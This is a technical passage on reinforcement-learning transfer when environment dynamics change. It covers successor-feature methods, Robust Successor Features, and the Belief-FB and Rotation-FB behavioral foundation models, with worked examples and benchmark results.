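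### Successor features for changing dynamics

Other researchers have tried to adapt the successor features themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) assumes that a linear map connects the new task's features with those of the old tasks, even if the maze or the robot has changed. The system learns both this map and the new task's features.

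Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021), in *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, make a looser assumption. They treat the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and combine them with data from the new environment using Gaussian process regression. The user sets the noise level to reflect how different the environments are. In one test, an agent that had learned to balance a 0.5-metre pole on a cart had to balance a 3-metre one. After 1,000 observations with the new pole, the method outperformed both a linear map and ordinary fine-tuning of the old features. The agent has to practise with the new pole first but doesn't need to know its length.

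The most direct extension gives the dynamics weights of their own. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, assume that every possible kernel is a weighted sum of known features of the transitions,

$$P(s,a,s') = \varphi(s,a,s')^\top p,$$

just as the reward is a weighted sum with weights $w$. In principle, the planner can then calculate an action value from $p$, $w$ and a stored matrix $\tau$, as $p^\top \tau(s,a)\, w$.

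However, this formula uses the new dynamics only for the next transition and the old ones for everything after that. For the risky action, suppose the stored dynamics have $p = 0$, where always taking the risk is worth 20, but the true probability is 0.2. Correcting only the first step gives $2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 16.4$, while the true value is 7.14. The correction removes only 28% of the error because the new probability also applies at every later step.

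Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on how far GPI with these values can fall short of the best policy. When only the reward differs, one stored policy for a similar task is enough for a small bound. When the dynamics differ, the bound also contains a term for the stored policy whose dynamics are furthest from the true ones. GPI takes the highest value, so one policy whose value is badly overestimated can determine the action. Adding a policy to the store can weaken GPI's guarantee when the dynamics change, but never when the dynamics are fixed and the values are accurate.

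The method was tested on a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a penalty for every step. After training on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty, it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average across 620 test combinations. A successor-feature network with the same training but no input for the dynamics averaged 86.7%. A version of the method trained with varying slip probability but a fixed step penalty reached 91.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on varying the reward. In these tests the agent received the true weights for both the reward and the dynamics, so it had to generalise to new dynamics but not identify them.

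### Behavioral foundation models under unseen dynamics

Behavioral foundation models have the same weakness as a stored list of policies, since they also learn how often each policy will visit each state. Training them on data from many environments doesn't solve the problem. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show why with a grid in which the doors' positions vary. The agent sees only its own coordinates, but the way to the goal from the same cell may be through a door on the left in one layout and on the right in another.

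A forward-backward model makes one prediction of future visits for each state, action and policy vector $z$. If its data come from both layouts, it learns an average of the two futures, and the resulting policy can be poor in both layouts. The same effect appears in the three-state example, where each of two actions is right under one kernel and wrong under the other. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both kernels would learn that each action succeeds half the time. It would value every policy at 2.37, although the right action under each kernel is worth 4.74. Bobrin and colleagues call this interference. They also prove a bound on the model's loss that includes an approximation error. This error can only grow as more environments are added, because the same two networks have to fit all of them.

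Their first remedy, Belief-FB, adds an estimate of the current dynamics.

1. A transformer network reads a short record of states, actions and next states, without rewards, and summarises it as a vector $h$.
2. During training, a second network has to predict each next state from the current state, the action and $h$. The same $h$ serves for the whole record, so it has to capture what stays constant, such as the layout or the wind.
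3. The forward network then takes $h$ as an extra input, and can learn different future visits for different dynamics.
4. In a new environment, the agent first explores at random. The transformer turns the record into $h$, the reward determines $z$ as usual, and the agent runs the resulting policy without further training.

The backward network doesn't receive $h$, because performance was worse when it did.

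The second remedy, Rotation-FB, also changes which policies the model trains on. A standard forward-backward model draws $z$ from all directions on a sphere, so policies for different layouts share the same directions. Rotation-FB draws $z$ from a cone around $h$, so environments with different dynamics use separate regions of the policy space, and learning about one interferes less with the others. Cones that are too wide overlap, and with cones that are too narrow the model learns too little variety within each environment. Bobrin and colleagues prove that separate regions make the bound depend on the largest region instead of the total number of environments. The proof assumes that each region has its own parameters, which is not strictly true when all regions share one network.

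They tested both methods in randomly generated four-room grids, in mazes that a moving point must cross, and with a simulated four-legged ant that must walk forward in wind. In each cell of the table, the first score is for dynamics seen in training and the second is for unseen dynamics. HILP, the strongest baseline on unseen dynamics in these three tests, learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between states.

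| Method | Four rooms | Point in a maze | Ant in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 |
| Forward-backward with environment label | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 |

Bobrin and colleagues summarise the improvement as up to twice the baselines' return. On unseen dynamics, Rotation-FB scored about three times as much as HILP in the four rooms, 2.2 times in the mazes and 1.6 times in the wind. In a fourth test, they trained on friction levels from 0.4 to 1.0 and tested on levels from 0.1 to 0.3. Rotation-FB scored 0.55, and the best earlier method scored 0.40.

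In the third row, a model that receives the number of its training environment does better than any other model on those environments, so the forward-backward method can store behaviour for many different dynamics. In a new environment the number carries no information, and the model does worse than one that doesn't receive a number.

The ant is the clearest example of a policy that depends on an estimated physical parameter. The training data covered 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle, and the test used four directions from the remaining quarter. Although the transformer was never given the wind direction, its vectors lay almost exactly on a circle, in the order of the wind directions, and the vectors for the unseen directions fell in the right places.

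Layouts have no such simple order, and the scores fell further on them. Training on more layouts helped up to about 25, after which performance levelled off.

The agent also needs enough evidence about its new environment. Performance was poor when the record was shorter than one episode, which is 100 steps in the four-room grids, but records longer than an episode didn't improve it further. The agent gathers this record before the task begins, so the scores don't include reward lost while exploring. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration may miss the states that distinguish one environment from another. For example, an agent that never goes near a door can't tell whether it is open.
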